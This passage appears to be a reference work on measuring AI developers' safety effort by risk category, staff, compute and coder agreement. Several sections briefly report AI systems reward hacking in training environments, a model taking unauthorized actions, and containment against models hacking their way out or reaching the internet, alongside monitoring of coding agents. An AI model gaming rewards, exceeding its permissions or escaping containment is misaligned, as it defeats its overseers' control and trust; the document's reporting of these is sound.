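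Bengio and colleagues mention that developers themselves could release AI more slowly, so that workers have time to adapt, or concentrate on AI that creates new tasks for people as well as automating old ones. The second option is difficult because it is often hard to predict whether a system will displace workers or help them. The same application may produce both the productivity gain and the job loss, so a developer that tried to prevent the loss might have to sell a less useful product.

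Measurement is valuable here, too. Bengio and colleagues say that data on AI use by occupation is scarce, so researchers often have to use a job's theoretical exposure to AI as a proxy. Developers have some of that data, and an index like Anthropic's could help a government decide which workers to retrain. The projects therefore count as serious work on the labour market, as long as a tally doesn't record them as safeguards.

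### Human autonomy

Work on human autonomy includes research on emotional reliance, skill loss and the habit of trusting AI too much. OpenAI has published figures on emotional reliance. According to Bengio and colleagues, it estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and about 0.07% show signs of an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. With 700 million weekly users, these percentages correspond to about a million people and 490,000 people respectively.

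The figures can't show whether ChatGPT caused any of this. People who are already vulnerable may use it more, and Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem. Finding out would require following people over a long period, and outside researchers rarely get access to the conversations they need.

Anthropic's economists collect data that bears on autonomy, although they present it as economics. In the June edition, Anthropic rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on how much it left to Claude's judgement. The rating was higher in Claude Code, the company's coding tool, than in its chat products for 26 of 31 kinds of output. A typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session that produced one contained a single instruction from a person.

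This measures how much people delegate, but not how delegating affects them. Heavy delegators in Anthropic's survey felt that their skills were becoming more valuable, but self-reports can't replace a test of those skills. In 2025, Bengio cited a study in which people could do more with ChatGPT's help but lost most of that gain when they no longer had access. To study skill loss properly, a developer would have to test what users can still do without the tool.

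There is some evidence that developers work on reducing these harms. Bengio and colleagues describe an evaluation in which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all reliably refused the most dangerous questions about suicide but gave different responses to less clear-cut ones, such as how to buy a gun most easily in the United States. The refusals suggest that all three developers had trained their models for the worst cases, whether or not they wrote papers about it.

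Companies have also made choices that could increase emotional reliance. Strauss and colleagues point out that Meta began allowing explicit romantic role-play with its chatbots after families had sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots. The lawsuits concerned teenagers who had formed romantic attachments to the chatbots, which allegedly encouraged them to harm themselves. A count of papers on autonomy would not include decisions like Meta's.

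### Privacy and copyright

Privacy and copyright risks overlap because AI models sometimes memorise text from their training data. A model that repeats a patient's record word for word violates the patient's privacy, and one that repeats a chapter of a novel may infringe copyright. A paper on preventing memorisation could therefore count toward either risk.

Developers have commercial reasons to work on privacy, since hospitals and banks won't buy a product that leaks their data. Bengio gives the example of Google, which trained its medical models only on public patient data after removing or replacing identifying details. This helps, but AI can often infer sensitive facts about people even from redacted text. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had a noticeable number of papers on privacy and security. Their category combines the two, so it is unclear how many of the papers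 were about protecting personal information rather than resisting attacks.

Anthropic studies usage with tools designed to preserve privacy, such as Clio. In 2025, Strauss and colleagues criticised Clio for covering people who use the company's app but not businesses that build on its models. Anthropic's Economic Index has since included business use. The privacy tools mainly limit the risk, created by usage research itself, that a company might pry into its customers' conversations. They do not address privacy risks from memorised training data.

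Copyright has attracted very little research. Strauss and colleagues found only two corporate papers on it up to March 2025, even though developers were facing nearly 30 copyright lawsuits. The study's keywords included "copyright law" and "data attribution", so it could have missed a paper that discussed memorisation without mentioning the law. But universities had only three such papers, which suggests the topic was unpopular in academia as well as in companies.

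Legal uncertainty has also made companies more secretive about their training data. Bengio warned that this secrecy makes all safety research harder for outsiders, because a model's behaviour depends heavily on its training data. The copyright dispute may therefore be holding back work on the other risks too. Tools that might settle some disputes, such as ways to filter huge datasets by licence, were still unreliable in January 2025.

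### The environment

Developers do a lot to measure labour market risks but little to reduce them. On environmental risks, by contrast, evidence up to January 2025 indicates that companies were spending heavily to reduce their emissions but disclosing little about what individual products emit.

Meta estimated that training its Llama 3 models caused emissions equivalent to 11,380 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and Google reported about 1,248 tonnes for Gemma 2. Anyone can download both families of models. Bengio found that most developers did not disclose such figures for the models behind their main products. In 2022, Google and Meta reported that 60% to 70% of the energy for their AI work went into running systems for users, so an estimate for each query would be more informative than a figure for training alone.

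To reduce emissions, Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of output from a reopened nuclear plant at Three Mile Island, enough for about 800,000 homes. Google signed a deal for power from small modular reactors. Meta bought as much renewable energy as it had used for training, although it is hard to verify that such purchases cause emissions cuts that wouldn't have happened anyway.

Hardware is also becoming more efficient, but not fast enough to offset the growth in computing. According to Bengio, the energy used per unit of computation fell 26% a year, while the computing power used for training grew about fourfold a year. If both trends held and nothing else changed, the energy used for training would almost triple each year (4 × 0.74 ≈ 3). Google's total emissions in 2023 were 13% higher than in 2022 and 48% higher than in 2019, which the company attributed to its growing use of data centres.

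These are efforts to reduce a systemic risk, even though engineers and energy buyers have financial as well as environmental reasons for them. It would be inconsistent to count a paper about energy use but leave out a nuclear power plant.

### Market concentration and single points of failure

The January 2025 edition puts these two problems in one section, but developers are in a very different position on each.

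Market concentration largely results from developers' own success. The more customers a company has, the more widely it can spread the cost of training a model, and the more data it collects for training the next one. Both make it harder for smaller companies to compete. To solve this problem, a developer would have to help its rivals or limit its own growth. Some free model releases may help rivals a little, but Bengio notes that large AI companies tend to buy small ones that do well.

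Single points of failure are a more technical risk, but in January 2025 Bengio found little research by anyone on how to predict or prevent them, and no established way to model how a failure would spread. Developers contribute indirectly when they make a popular model more reliable or harder to attack, since this also makes a widespread failure less likely. A tally would normally count that work under malfunctions or malicious use.

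Reliability research doesn't reduce shared dependence on one model. Suppose ten hospitals each use a different model, and each model has one serious bug a year on average. That makes ten bugs a year, each affecting one hospital. If all ten hospitals use the same model, there is one bug a year, but it affects all of them at once. Making that model twice as reliable would mean one bug every two years, but each bug would still affect all ten hospitals at once.

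Using several developers' models might not fully solve the problem either. Bengio and colleagues report that separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways, so they may have the same weaknesses. Developers could test this by comparing how their models fail, but they would have to share information they usually keep private.

### The global research divide

Much of the data that developers publish about countries concerns a different gap, in how much people use AI. The September 2025 edition of *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, by Appel, McCrory and colleagues, found that Claude use was concentrated in a small number of regions. Microsoft has estimated AI use by country, largely from anonymised data on Windows users. More than half of working-age people use AI in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, compared with under 10% in many lower-income economies.

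This is an adoption gap, whereas the research divide is about who can develop AI. The United Arab Emirates could have the highest adoption rate in the world and still depend on American models. Counting adoption studies under the research divide would credit developers with work on a risk they hadn't studied.

Companies have put money into narrowing the divide, however. They run training programmes in AI and digital skills across Africa, Latin America and Asia, and Microsoft announced a $1 billion initiative in Kenya that includes a data centre campus. Downloadable models also help researchers who can't afford to train their own, although these models tend to work less well in non-Western languages.

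It is doubtful that any of this narrows the divide. Bengio found no evidence that skills training helps countries produce significant AI models, and considered the new data centres unlikely to make a meaningful difference. Companies also have a business reason to run these programmes, since they want customers in those regions. Developers are doing this work, but research on whether it succeeds seems to be missing.

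### The gaps compared

The table's grades for developers' work on each risk are this reference's own judgement. The evidence covers Anthropic much better than OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or Microsoft, and much of the evidence for the rows below the first two dates from before April 2025. "Almost none" therefore means little sign of work so far, and a few good papers from any of the five companies could change that grade.

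| Risk | Measuring | Reducing | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labour market | Substantial | Almost none | Anthropic's usage index, survey, hiring study and economic scenarios, which inform policy but protect no jobs |
| Human autonomy | Some | Some | OpenAI's figures on emotional attachment; reliable refusals of the most dangerous questions about suicide |
| Privacy | Some | Some | Google DeepMind's papers on privacy and security; removal of identifying details from medical data |
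| Copyright | Almost none | Almost none | Two corporate papers up to March 2025; less disclosure of training data |
| Environment | Some | Some | Training emissions from Meta and Google; nuclear and renewable energy, though Google's emissions still rose |
| Market concentration | Almost none | Almost none | Developers' own growth adds to the risk; free models may help rivals a little |
| Single points of failure | Almost none | Some, indirectly | Little research by anyone; reliability and security work makes shared failures rarer |
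| Global research divide | Almost none | Some | Training programmes, a planned data centre campus in Kenya and free models, with no evidence yet that they work |

Market concentration seems to be among the risks developers work on least, as one might expect, since powerful companies have little reason to study their own power. The same reasoning applies to the research divide, but developers do more about it because they at least spend money on it. They do less about copyright than about the divide. The grades for concentration are the least certain in the table because none of the existing counts of developers' papers has a category for it.

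### What the 2026 list leaves out

The 2026 edition keeps only the first two of the table's eight rows, so a tally based on that edition would leave out both rows in which developers do almost no work of either kind.

A hypothetical developer that publishes 30 papers on the labour market, ten on human autonomy, and none on other systemic risks would cover every systemic risk in the 2026 list. The same papers would cover only one of the six in the January 2025 list, which has no section for the ten on autonomy.

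Some of the dropped topics appear elsewhere in the 2026 edition. In their chapter on risk management, Bengio and colleagues discuss single points of failure as one of ten challenges for policymakers, and say that wider adoption of AI has added potential points of failure. They also mention there that companies' secrecy about training data can hide the use of copyrighted work. Someone who used the risk chapter's section titles as categories would miss these passages, so a tally of systemic risks should use the seven risks from both editions and record a zero where developers have done nothing.

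### Why some risks get so little attention

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives. Detailed records of how people use a product could reveal that it manipulates them or leaks their data, which could help someone sue the company. Most systemic risks involve harms that are spread over many people, slow to appear, or hard to trace to their source, and Bengio and colleagues argue more generally that companies have less reason to prevent such harms.

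This doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because universities have no chatbot to sell, and the figures that Strauss and colleagues collected don't suggest that they neglected these topics any less than companies did. Behavioural topics such as persuasion and sycophancy accounted for six of 1,527 corporate papers and 16 of 3,578 academic ones, or about 0.4% in both cases. Copyright accounted for about 0.13% of corporate papers and 0.08% of academic ones. These numbers are tiny, and they leave out 2026.

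Commercial incentives may still be part of the reason, because academics depend on companies for data. If a company won't study emotional reliance and nobody else can see its users' conversations, neither the company nor academics will publish much. Companies sometimes release figures that make them look bad, as OpenAI did with its estimates of users in crisis, but they choose what to release and outsiders can't easily check it.

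Developers can fairly say that some of these problems are not theirs to solve. Only governments can raise taxes to support displaced workers or enforce competition law. The research divide depends partly on electricity grids and internet networks, which would cost billions of dollars in a country like Nigeria. Official statistics also show job losses better than chatbot logs do. This argument is weakest for human autonomy and privacy, because developers hold the data and decide how the product behaves.

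Another explanation is that developers do work on these risks but call it something else. Lawyers handle copyright disputes, energy buyers sign contracts with power plants, and policy staff talk to governments about jobs. Very little of this work leads to a research paper, and the people doing it might not consider it AI safety.

How much of Anthropic's safety work appears to address systemic risks depends on which teams count as safety teams. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page credits 51 posts to the alignment team, 38 to the Frontier Red Team, which tests for dangerous capabilities, and 35 to interpretability. It credits another 26 to the economics team and 25 to the societal impacts team. Someone who counted only the first three teams would find 124 posts and might conclude that Anthropic ignores systemic risks. Adding the other two would raise the total to 175, with 29% from teams that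 study AI's effects on people and the economy, though not all of those posts are about risks.

Anthropic no longer separates these kinds of work so sharply. In 2026, it brought its Frontier Red Team, societal impacts team and economic researchers together in a new Anthropic Institute, which Clark leads. The institute's research agenda (Anthropic, 2026) has four areas: economic diffusion, threats and resilience, AI systems in the wild, and AI-driven research and development. Those titles cover the labour market and could include human autonomy, but none mentions copyright, the environment or market concentration.

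## Can safety staff be sorted in the same way?

A company could roughly sort its own safety staff into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks by asking them what they work on. Outsiders would find staff harder to sort than papers, because anyone can read a paper's abstract, but the main developers don't publish how many people work on safety or which harms those people are trying to prevent.

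### What companies disclose

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) asked nine companies for each technical safety team's name, mission and approximate number of full-time researchers and engineers, with each person counted once under their main team.

Five companies completed the survey, and only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number ("10+"). OpenAI named two leaders and eight subteams or projects, such as mechanistic interpretability and alignment evaluations. Anthropic listed alignment science, interpretability, its Frontier Red Team, safeguards "and more". Meta named a team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment, and another for AI security. Google DeepMind seems to have left the question blank. xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond to the survey, according to Axios. The institute's reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

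Z.ai may not have cut anyone, even though its answer is far below the "20~30" people it reported for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025). The earlier figure covered its evaluation, safety and post-training teams (post-training turns a raw model into a usable product), while the later figure covers only what the company calls its Safety Center.

These answers are decent evidence that the teams exist, but they don't show how the teams compare in size, since a subteam could have two people or fifty. Team pages and job advertisements have the same problem. Five advertised interpretability jobs could mean that a team is growing or that five people have left.

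### A count from public profiles

One outside count does give numbers. For a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), Parmy Olson asked AI labs for staffing figures. They declined, so she turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, as she explains in the version republished as Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*

Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. It identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic. The four companies together had more than 11,000 employees, so these people made up at most 3.4% of the staff.

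That number could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, who earn rewards for reporting flaws and often aren't employees. It would also have missed people whose safety work isn't mentioned online. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimate was too low, but none offered a better one. The companies have an obvious interest in a higher figure, but only they know the real number.

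The count of 373 can't be sorted into the three categories either, because the column doesn't break it down. It covers work on aligning AI with human values (possibly malfunctions), on security (possibly malicious use), and on preventing chatbots from sending users into psychosis (possibly human autonomy).

Olson takes the small share of safety staff as a sign of misplaced priorities. She may be right, but two of her own examples show that headcount is a poor measure of results. The core team for DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on protein folding was about a dozen people, out of a workforce of about 4,000. Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, had one main author.

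Estimates of growth are no more reliable. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts growth in technical safety staff across the whole field, not just at developers, at 21% a year. Its estimates for non-technical organisations rest partly on guesses about what share of their staff work on AI safety. One reader asked why the analysis included Google DeepMind among those organisations but left out Anthropic and OpenAI, which also have governance teams.

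### Why people are harder to sort than papers

Companies organise staff by function, and a function may serve several purposes. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* divides the company's priorities into security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Safeguards, which prevent dangerous use of its models, fit the malicious use category well. Alignment, which is meant to stop models from causing harm autonomously, mostly fits malfunctions. Security covers theft, sabotage and manipulation of the models, and policy staff might work on any risk. None of the four areas is specifically about effects on society, such as job losses.

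Even if every company answered the Future of Life Institute's survey in full, safety staff still couldn't be sorted by risk category, because the survey divides safety work into immediate product safety and longer-term research. Product safety includes both training on human feedback, which can address malfunctions, and jailbreak prevention, which is mostly about malicious use.

People also change what they work on. Andrea Vallone led OpenAI's research on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or mental health problems, then joined Anthropic's alignment team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. She would count towards malfunctions if sorted by the name of her new team, but could count towards human autonomy, a systemic risk, if sorted by her earlier research. If she now divides her time between the two,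 a rule that assigns each person to one main team will put some of her work in the wrong category.

Some people who do safety work aren't on a safety team. Anthropic told Olson that safety was "not siloed into one function", a convenient claim, but one with some support. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks it uses to train models, for about a month in April. It asked the staff responsible for the environments to test and fix them during the freeze. Over 10% of the environments had problems, including reward hacking. Those employees were reducing malfunctions, but a count of the alignment team would probably miss them.

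Counts also differ in which departments they include. A security engineer may protect both a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and the payroll system. Trust and safety staff, who deal with abusive users, may be in a customer operations department. Policy staff may work on safety standards and also lobby for cheaper electricity.

### A safety staff of 100

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a developer has 100 safety staff:

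- 30 in alignment
- 15 in interpretability
- 15 in dangerous-capability evaluations
- 25 in misuse safeguards
- 10 in security
- 5 in economic and societal research

Alignment staff go under malfunctions, misuse safeguards staff under malicious use, and economic and societal research staff under systemic risks. The other 40 people work on interpretability, evaluations or security, and could be addressing either malfunctions or malicious use. Papers on interpretability and evaluations had the same ambiguity. Security work can prevent theft or contain a misbehaving model.

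If *y* of those 40 people work on malfunctions, that category has 30 + *y* people, malicious use has 65 − *y*, and systemic risks has 5. Malfunctions could have 30 to 70 people and malicious use 25 to 65. Both ranges are 40 percentage points wide because 40% of the staff could belong to either category. The equivalent range for Delaney and colleagues' 80 papers was more than twice as wide.

The staff range looks better partly because the example assumes that all alignment work belongs in one category. If half of the 30 worked on human feedback, which could go in either category, malfunctions would range from 15 to 70 and malicious use from 25 to 80.

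Changing who counts as safety staff matters just as much. The table uses the original assumptions and changes only which departments are included. It assumes that all trust and safety staff work on malicious use and that policy staff could belong in any category.

| Who counts | Total | Malfunctions | Malicious use | Systemic risks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original 100 | 100 | 30%–70% | 25%–65% | 5% |
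| Without security | 90 | 33%–67% | 28%–61% | 6% |
| With 50 trust and safety staff | 150 | 20%–47% | 50%–77% | 3% |
| With 10 policy staff | 110 | 27%–73% | 23%–68% | 5%–14% |

If trust and safety staff are counted, malicious use accounts for at least half of the total, even though the staff do the same work either way. A company could include that department to look serious about malicious use or leave it out to look serious about loss of control.

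The company could narrow these ranges quickly by asking its 40 open staff how they spent the past month. Someone who spent three weeks on biological weapons tests and one on tests for deception would count as 0.75 of a person under malicious use and 0.25 under malfunctions. Staff are easier to sort than papers in this respect, but the method depends on the company's cooperation, and much interpretability work would still have no single purpose.

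### The 150 engineers

Starting in early April 2026, Anthropic temporarily redirected roughly 150 product engineers to "security, reliability, and privacy", but it doesn't break that number down. Researchers also moved from training models to safeguards and security, though the company doesn't say how many.

In the January 2025 edition's list, security falls mainly under malicious use, reliability under malfunctions, and privacy under systemic risks. Anthropic hasn't published how many engineers went to each, so almost any split among the three categories is possible.

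Even an exact split of engineers between kinds of work wouldn't be enough to sort them by risk category. Suppose that 50 engineers went to each kind of work. The security engineers could count under malicious use or malfunctions, because Anthropic says its security effort guards both against outsiders who might break in or steal its models and against its own models, which might hack their way out. Malfunctions would therefore have 50 to 100 engineers, malicious use 0 to 50, and systemic risks 50. The 2026 edition has no section on privacy, so under that edition the 50 privacy engineers would have no named risk.

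"Reliability" may also mean something different for staff, because software companies often use the word for keeping services running. An engineer who prevents outages might do more to reduce single points of failure, which the 2025 edition lists as a systemic risk, than to stop models from inventing court cases.

Some of the measures would be hard to divide between risk categories, even for the people who carried them out. One was to reduce the number of accounts with permanent access to systems containing model weights or customer data, which protects against theft and privacy violations. Another was to block outgoing traffic from the company's computing clusters by default, which makes it harder for a thief to send a model out and for a model to reach the internet by itself.

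The label can also change when others report the move. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes the engineers as moving to the "security, reliability and privacy teams", whereas Fortune (2026) mentions only "security work". Someone relying on Fortune's wording would have no reason to put any of the 150 under systemic risks.

The result also depends on when staff are counted. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had met them by early summer. If Glass.ai had repeated its count in May and found all 150, its figure for Anthropic would have risen from 119 to 269. A count in the autumn might have missed most of them.

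Measuring time worked would avoid this. If all 150 people had worked on the project for three months, they would have contributed 37.5 person-years, regardless of when they were counted. Three months is only an illustration, since Anthropic hasn't said how long each team took.

### Research by AI agents

Headcounts are also getting worse as a measure because AI agents now do some of the work. Wilmers and colleagues found that the agents Anthropic employees direct already work far more hours than the employees themselves, though the ratio for safety staff could be quite different from the company-wide ratio.

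Some AI agents work specifically on safety. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* introduced A3, an "Automated Alignment Agent" for safety fine-tuning, which is further training to make a model behave more safely. OpenAI lists "Automating Alignment" among its safety subteams and projects in its answer to the Future of Life Institute.

In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's experiment, five agents worked for up to 48 hours on each of ten alignment failures. That is at most 10 × 5 × 48 = 2,400 agent-hours, more than a person normally works in a year, and a staff count would include none of those hours.

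However, adding 2,400 hours to a tally of staff time would be a mistake. An agent may run several experiments while a person is still reading about one, or spend a night on an idea that an experienced researcher would have rejected in a minute. There is no accepted way to convert agent-hours to person-hours, and any conversion rate would go out of date with the next model.

One argument for continuing to count people is that their attention may limit the work. At Anthropic, for example, people had to review the training environments that automated monitors flagged, and by spring 2026 problems were arising faster than staff could filter or fix them. Reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. More reviewers might have helped with the backlog, but the work also needed better judgement, which a headcount can't measure.

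Agents may also change how effort is divided among risks. They are easiest to use where a test can automatically score their results, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Anthropic acknowledges that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and that the experiment didn't measure political bias. A plan to protect junior workers' jobs seems even harder to score automatically.

If agents mostly speed up work on measurable malfunctions, that category could receive far more research while its share of staff stays the same. That share could even fall as the research increases, if the company moves people to problems that agents can't handle. Someone looking only at headcounts would then think the company had become less interested in malfunctions.

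### Staff time, compute and money

Compute, meaning the computing power a company uses, would capture some of what staff counts miss. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it monitors its internal coding agents with a frontier-class reasoning model set to maximum effort. This could take a lot of computing power but relatively few people. Anthropic once undid three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after noticing signs of reward hacking. This discarded the compute used in those three days, though the decision may have taken a few people an afternoon.

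Compute is also hard to attribute to safety work, because a developer can teach a model to refuse harmful requests and to write better code in the same training run, and nobody can say objectively how much of the run was for safety. Announcements aren't evidence of how much compute safety researchers actually used, since a company may not do what it announced. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power for safety research when it announced its Superalignment team in 2023, but dissolved the team within a year, as Mint recounts.

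A count of a developer's employees would leave out the outside people it funds to do safety work. Google DeepMind, for example, pays external organisations to test its models, and OpenAI has a $2 million grant programme for independent research on AI and mental health. A spending total can include this outside work along with staff and compute.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit connected to the company, has committed an initial $25 billion to health and "technical solutions to AI resilience". It plans to invest at least $1 billion of that within a year, with AI resilience as a core focus. It is unclear from these announcements how much will go to safety, and it is debatable whether a foundation's spending counts as the developer's own effort. The same question applies to staff, since Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to the foundation to lead its resilience work.

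The choice of unit can change the result even when all the figures are exact. Suppose a developer has only two safety projects, each with five people who cost $500,000 a year. One trains models to resist jailbreaks, and the other surveys workers about AI's effects on their jobs.

| Unit | Jailbreak resistance | Worker survey | Malicious use's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | 5 people | 5 people | 50% |
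| Compute | $10 million | $0.1 million | 99% |
| Total money | $12.5 million | $2.6 million | 83% |

The developer divides its safety staff equally between malicious use and systemic risks, but it uses almost none of its safety compute on systemic risks, mostly because surveys don't need much computing power.

Measuring safety work by spending can also overstate the work done on systemic risks. Under the 2025 edition, a long contract for nuclear power might count as work on environmental risk, and it could cost more than all the safety researchers' salaries combined. Most of that money would buy electricity that the company needed anyway.

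Staff time is the most useful of the three for comparing categories, because it doesn't favour work that needs expensive hardware and can account for temporary moves and people who divide their week. Agents' compute should go on a separate line, since nobody knows how to convert it to person-hours. Developers would have to supply both figures, and in 2026 most of them wouldn't say how many people were on their safety teams.

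## How should the sorting be done, and would two people agree on it?

Whether a tally counts papers or staff time, someone has to read a description of each piece of work and choose a category. If a second reader would often choose a different category, the totals depend partly on who did the sorting.

### Measuring agreement

The obvious measure is the share of papers that two readers, or coders, put in the same category. But if most papers belong in one category, two coders will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

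kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means the coders always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance. By convention, researchers call 0.41 to 0.60 moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect.

Suppose two coders sort 80 papers, and each puts 70% under malfunctions, 20% under malicious use and 10% under systemic risks. If they assigned labels at random in these proportions, they would both choose malfunctions for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the papers, malicious use for 4% and systemic risks for 1%, so chance agreement is 54%. If the coders agree on 80% of the papers, kappa is (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.57.

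Both coders would publish the same totals (56, 16 and 8) even though they disagree about 16 of the 80 papers, so matching totals don't prove that coders agree. With only 80 papers, the kappa is also imprecise. A common approximation puts its 95% confidence interval at about 0.37 to 0.76, from below "moderate" to nearly the top of "substantial".

### The nearest precedent

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether coders agree on the International AI Safety Report's three categories. The closest work is *Whose Safety?*, in which two researchers ask whether AI safety research deals with racism against Black people. They argue that the scope of "AI safety" determines whose harm counts as a catastrophe and whose counts only as bias.

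They collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. A language model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek then put each paper into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. They told the model to choose safety or ethics when in doubt, because a later stage could remove wrongly included papers but couldn't recover lost ones. This left 8,374 papers.

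In the second stage, another DeepSeek model classified each paper's safety or ethics concern as a side note, one of several equal goals, or the main goal. The researchers removed the papers in which it was a side note, which left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

They deliberately defined safety more narrowly than the International AI Safety Report does. Their definition covers work on making highly capable systems safe from misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk, because those dangers trigger action under companies' own safety frameworks. This spreads the report's malfunctions category across three of the four classes. Loss of control goes under safety, most research on bias under ethics, and everyday reliability in its own class, so the totals can't be converted into the report's categories.

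Under this definition, safety papers rose from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they outnumbered ethics papers. Only eight safety papers mentioned race in the abstract, and none named Black communities. The researchers acknowledge that this is partly because the definition classes most work on social bias as ethics, so they also recorded each abstract's vocabulary, whatever the paper's class. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described the racial harm in the language of safety.

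They also found that 37% of the safety abstracts didn't describe any harm. This matters more for a tally by risk, because anyone who had to choose a risk category for those papers from the abstract alone would be guessing.

### Why 85% agreement can mean different things

To test the labels, the researchers had a model from a different family, Google's Gemma 4, label samples of the papers with the same instructions. The models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper in the first stage, with a kappa of 0.89.

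On three questions in the second stage, the models agreed 85% of the time, but the kappas differed widely. The last column shows the chance agreement, which we calculated from the published figures.

| Question | Agreement | Kappa | Implied chance agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the safety or ethics concern at least an equal goal? | 85% | 0.46 | About 72% |
| Does the abstract mention harm to people or social groups? | 85% | 0.70 | About 50% |
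| Which group of topics does the paper belong to? | 85% | 0.83 | About 12% |

The first question has the lowest kappa because most papers got the same answer. DeepSeek's model judged the concern to be at least an equal goal in 77% of the screened papers. If Gemma had given that answer equally often, chance agreement would have been 0.77² + 0.23², or about 0.65, and kappa would have been 0.58.

A kappa as low as 0.46 implies that Gemma kept about 91% of the papers, so most of the disagreements were papers that Gemma kept and DeepSeek's model removed. If Gemma had done all the sorting, the study would have had roughly 7,600 safety and ethics papers instead of 6,408.

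Disagreements between coders can cancel out in a tally's totals when they run in both directions, but if one coder is consistently more lenient, the totals shift. Kappa alone doesn't distinguish between these cases, so researchers should also publish each coder's totals.

The high kappa for topic groups is encouraging, but most of the safety groups are closer to techniques than to harms. One is interpretability, and another includes red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Gemma was also given each paper's class beforehand, so it couldn't disagree about whether the paper concerned safety or ethics. The result suggests that coders can agree on how researchers work, but it doesn't show that they would agree on which harm the researchers hope to prevent.

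### Agreement and accuracy

Two coders can agree and both be wrong. If both assumed that interpretability always concerns loss of control, they would agree on every interpretability paper but misclassify those about catching criminals. Two language models may also make the same mistake because their training data is similar.

One of the researchers labelled the papers on which the models disagreed, using only their titles and abstracts. The researcher's 131 labels matched the DeepSeek models' labels in 96 cases (73%). They matched in 29 of 34 cases on whether the safety or ethics concern was at least an equal goal, but in only 12 of 30 on the first-stage screening. In the other 18, the model had kept a paper that the researcher would have dropped, which is the kind of error the instructions were meant to favour.

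The researcher checked only papers on which the models disagreed, so the 73% is not an accuracy rate for the whole study. Only one person did the checking, so nobody knows whether two people would have agreed.

How a paper is classified can depend more on the definitions than on who applies them. When both models used the same definitions, they chose the same one of the four classes for 95% of papers. But *Whose Safety?* classified as safety only 27% of the 1,882 papers that *Mind the Gap!* had put in that category using a broader definition. It put almost a third under reliability and explainability, and another third under general machine learning. Clear rules about what belongs in each category would probably improve a tally more than better coders would.

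### A procedure for coders

The procedure below is this reference's own proposal, and nobody has tested it.

1. Fix the edition. The January 2025 list, with human autonomy added from 2026, gives four kinds of malicious use, three kinds of malfunction and seven systemic risks. Where the editions differ, write down which one applies. For instance, passive loss of control, in which people gradually hand decisions to AI, could go under human autonomy, as in 2026.

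2. Define the unit. A study counts once, even if the developer published it as a blog post, a preprint and a conference paper. If several institutions wrote it, each gets credit for its share of the authors. For staff, the unit could be one month of one person's time.

3. Code harm and technique separately. One column records what the researchers say they want to prevent, and another records how they go about it. Before choosing a harm, the coder copies the shortest phrase that supports the choice. *Whose Safety?* required this of its model before it coded how a paper dealt with race. The phrase lets anyone see why a paper ended up where it did. Coders should read the introduction as well as the abstract, since some papers name the harm only there.

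4. Split malfunctions into reliability, bias and loss of control. Publish the three totals separately, even if a combined total appears beside them.

5. Keep a column for cross-category work. If a paper names harms in two categories, mark both, but count the paper once in the overall total. Giving half a paper to each category would imply that the researchers divided their effort equally, which the coder can't know.

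6. Allow "none named". The interpretability paper by Gurnee and colleagues, which began with a question about human consciousness, would get this label. Coders shouldn't fill the gap by guessing from the technique or from the developer's reputation.

7. Code twice and blind. Two people sort all the papers without seeing each other's choices or the developer's name. They practise on a few dozen papers, clarify the rules, and then start on papers they haven't seen. If they discuss their disagreements afterwards, they keep the original choices for calculating agreement.

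8. Publish ranges. The low figure for a category is the number of papers that both coders put there and nowhere else. The high figure includes every paper that either coder put there.

Coders also need a rule for cases where the three definitions overlap. One workable rule is to ask first whether any person wants the harm to happen. If so, it is malicious use. If not, it is a systemic risk if the harm could occur even when the system works as intended, and a malfunction otherwise.

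Under this rule, a companion app that its developer optimised for engagement is a systemic risk if users become dependent on it, provided nobody wanted to harm them. The rule's one obvious weakness is that if a hiring tool disadvantages women because its user wants it to, this counts as malicious use, although most researchers would call it bias. The column for cross-category work can record both.

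To see what the ranges add, suppose the two coders agree on 64 of the 80 papers: 50 about malfunctions, 9 about malicious use and 5 about systemic risks.

| Category | Each coder's total | Low figure | High figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malfunctions | 56 | 50 | 62 |
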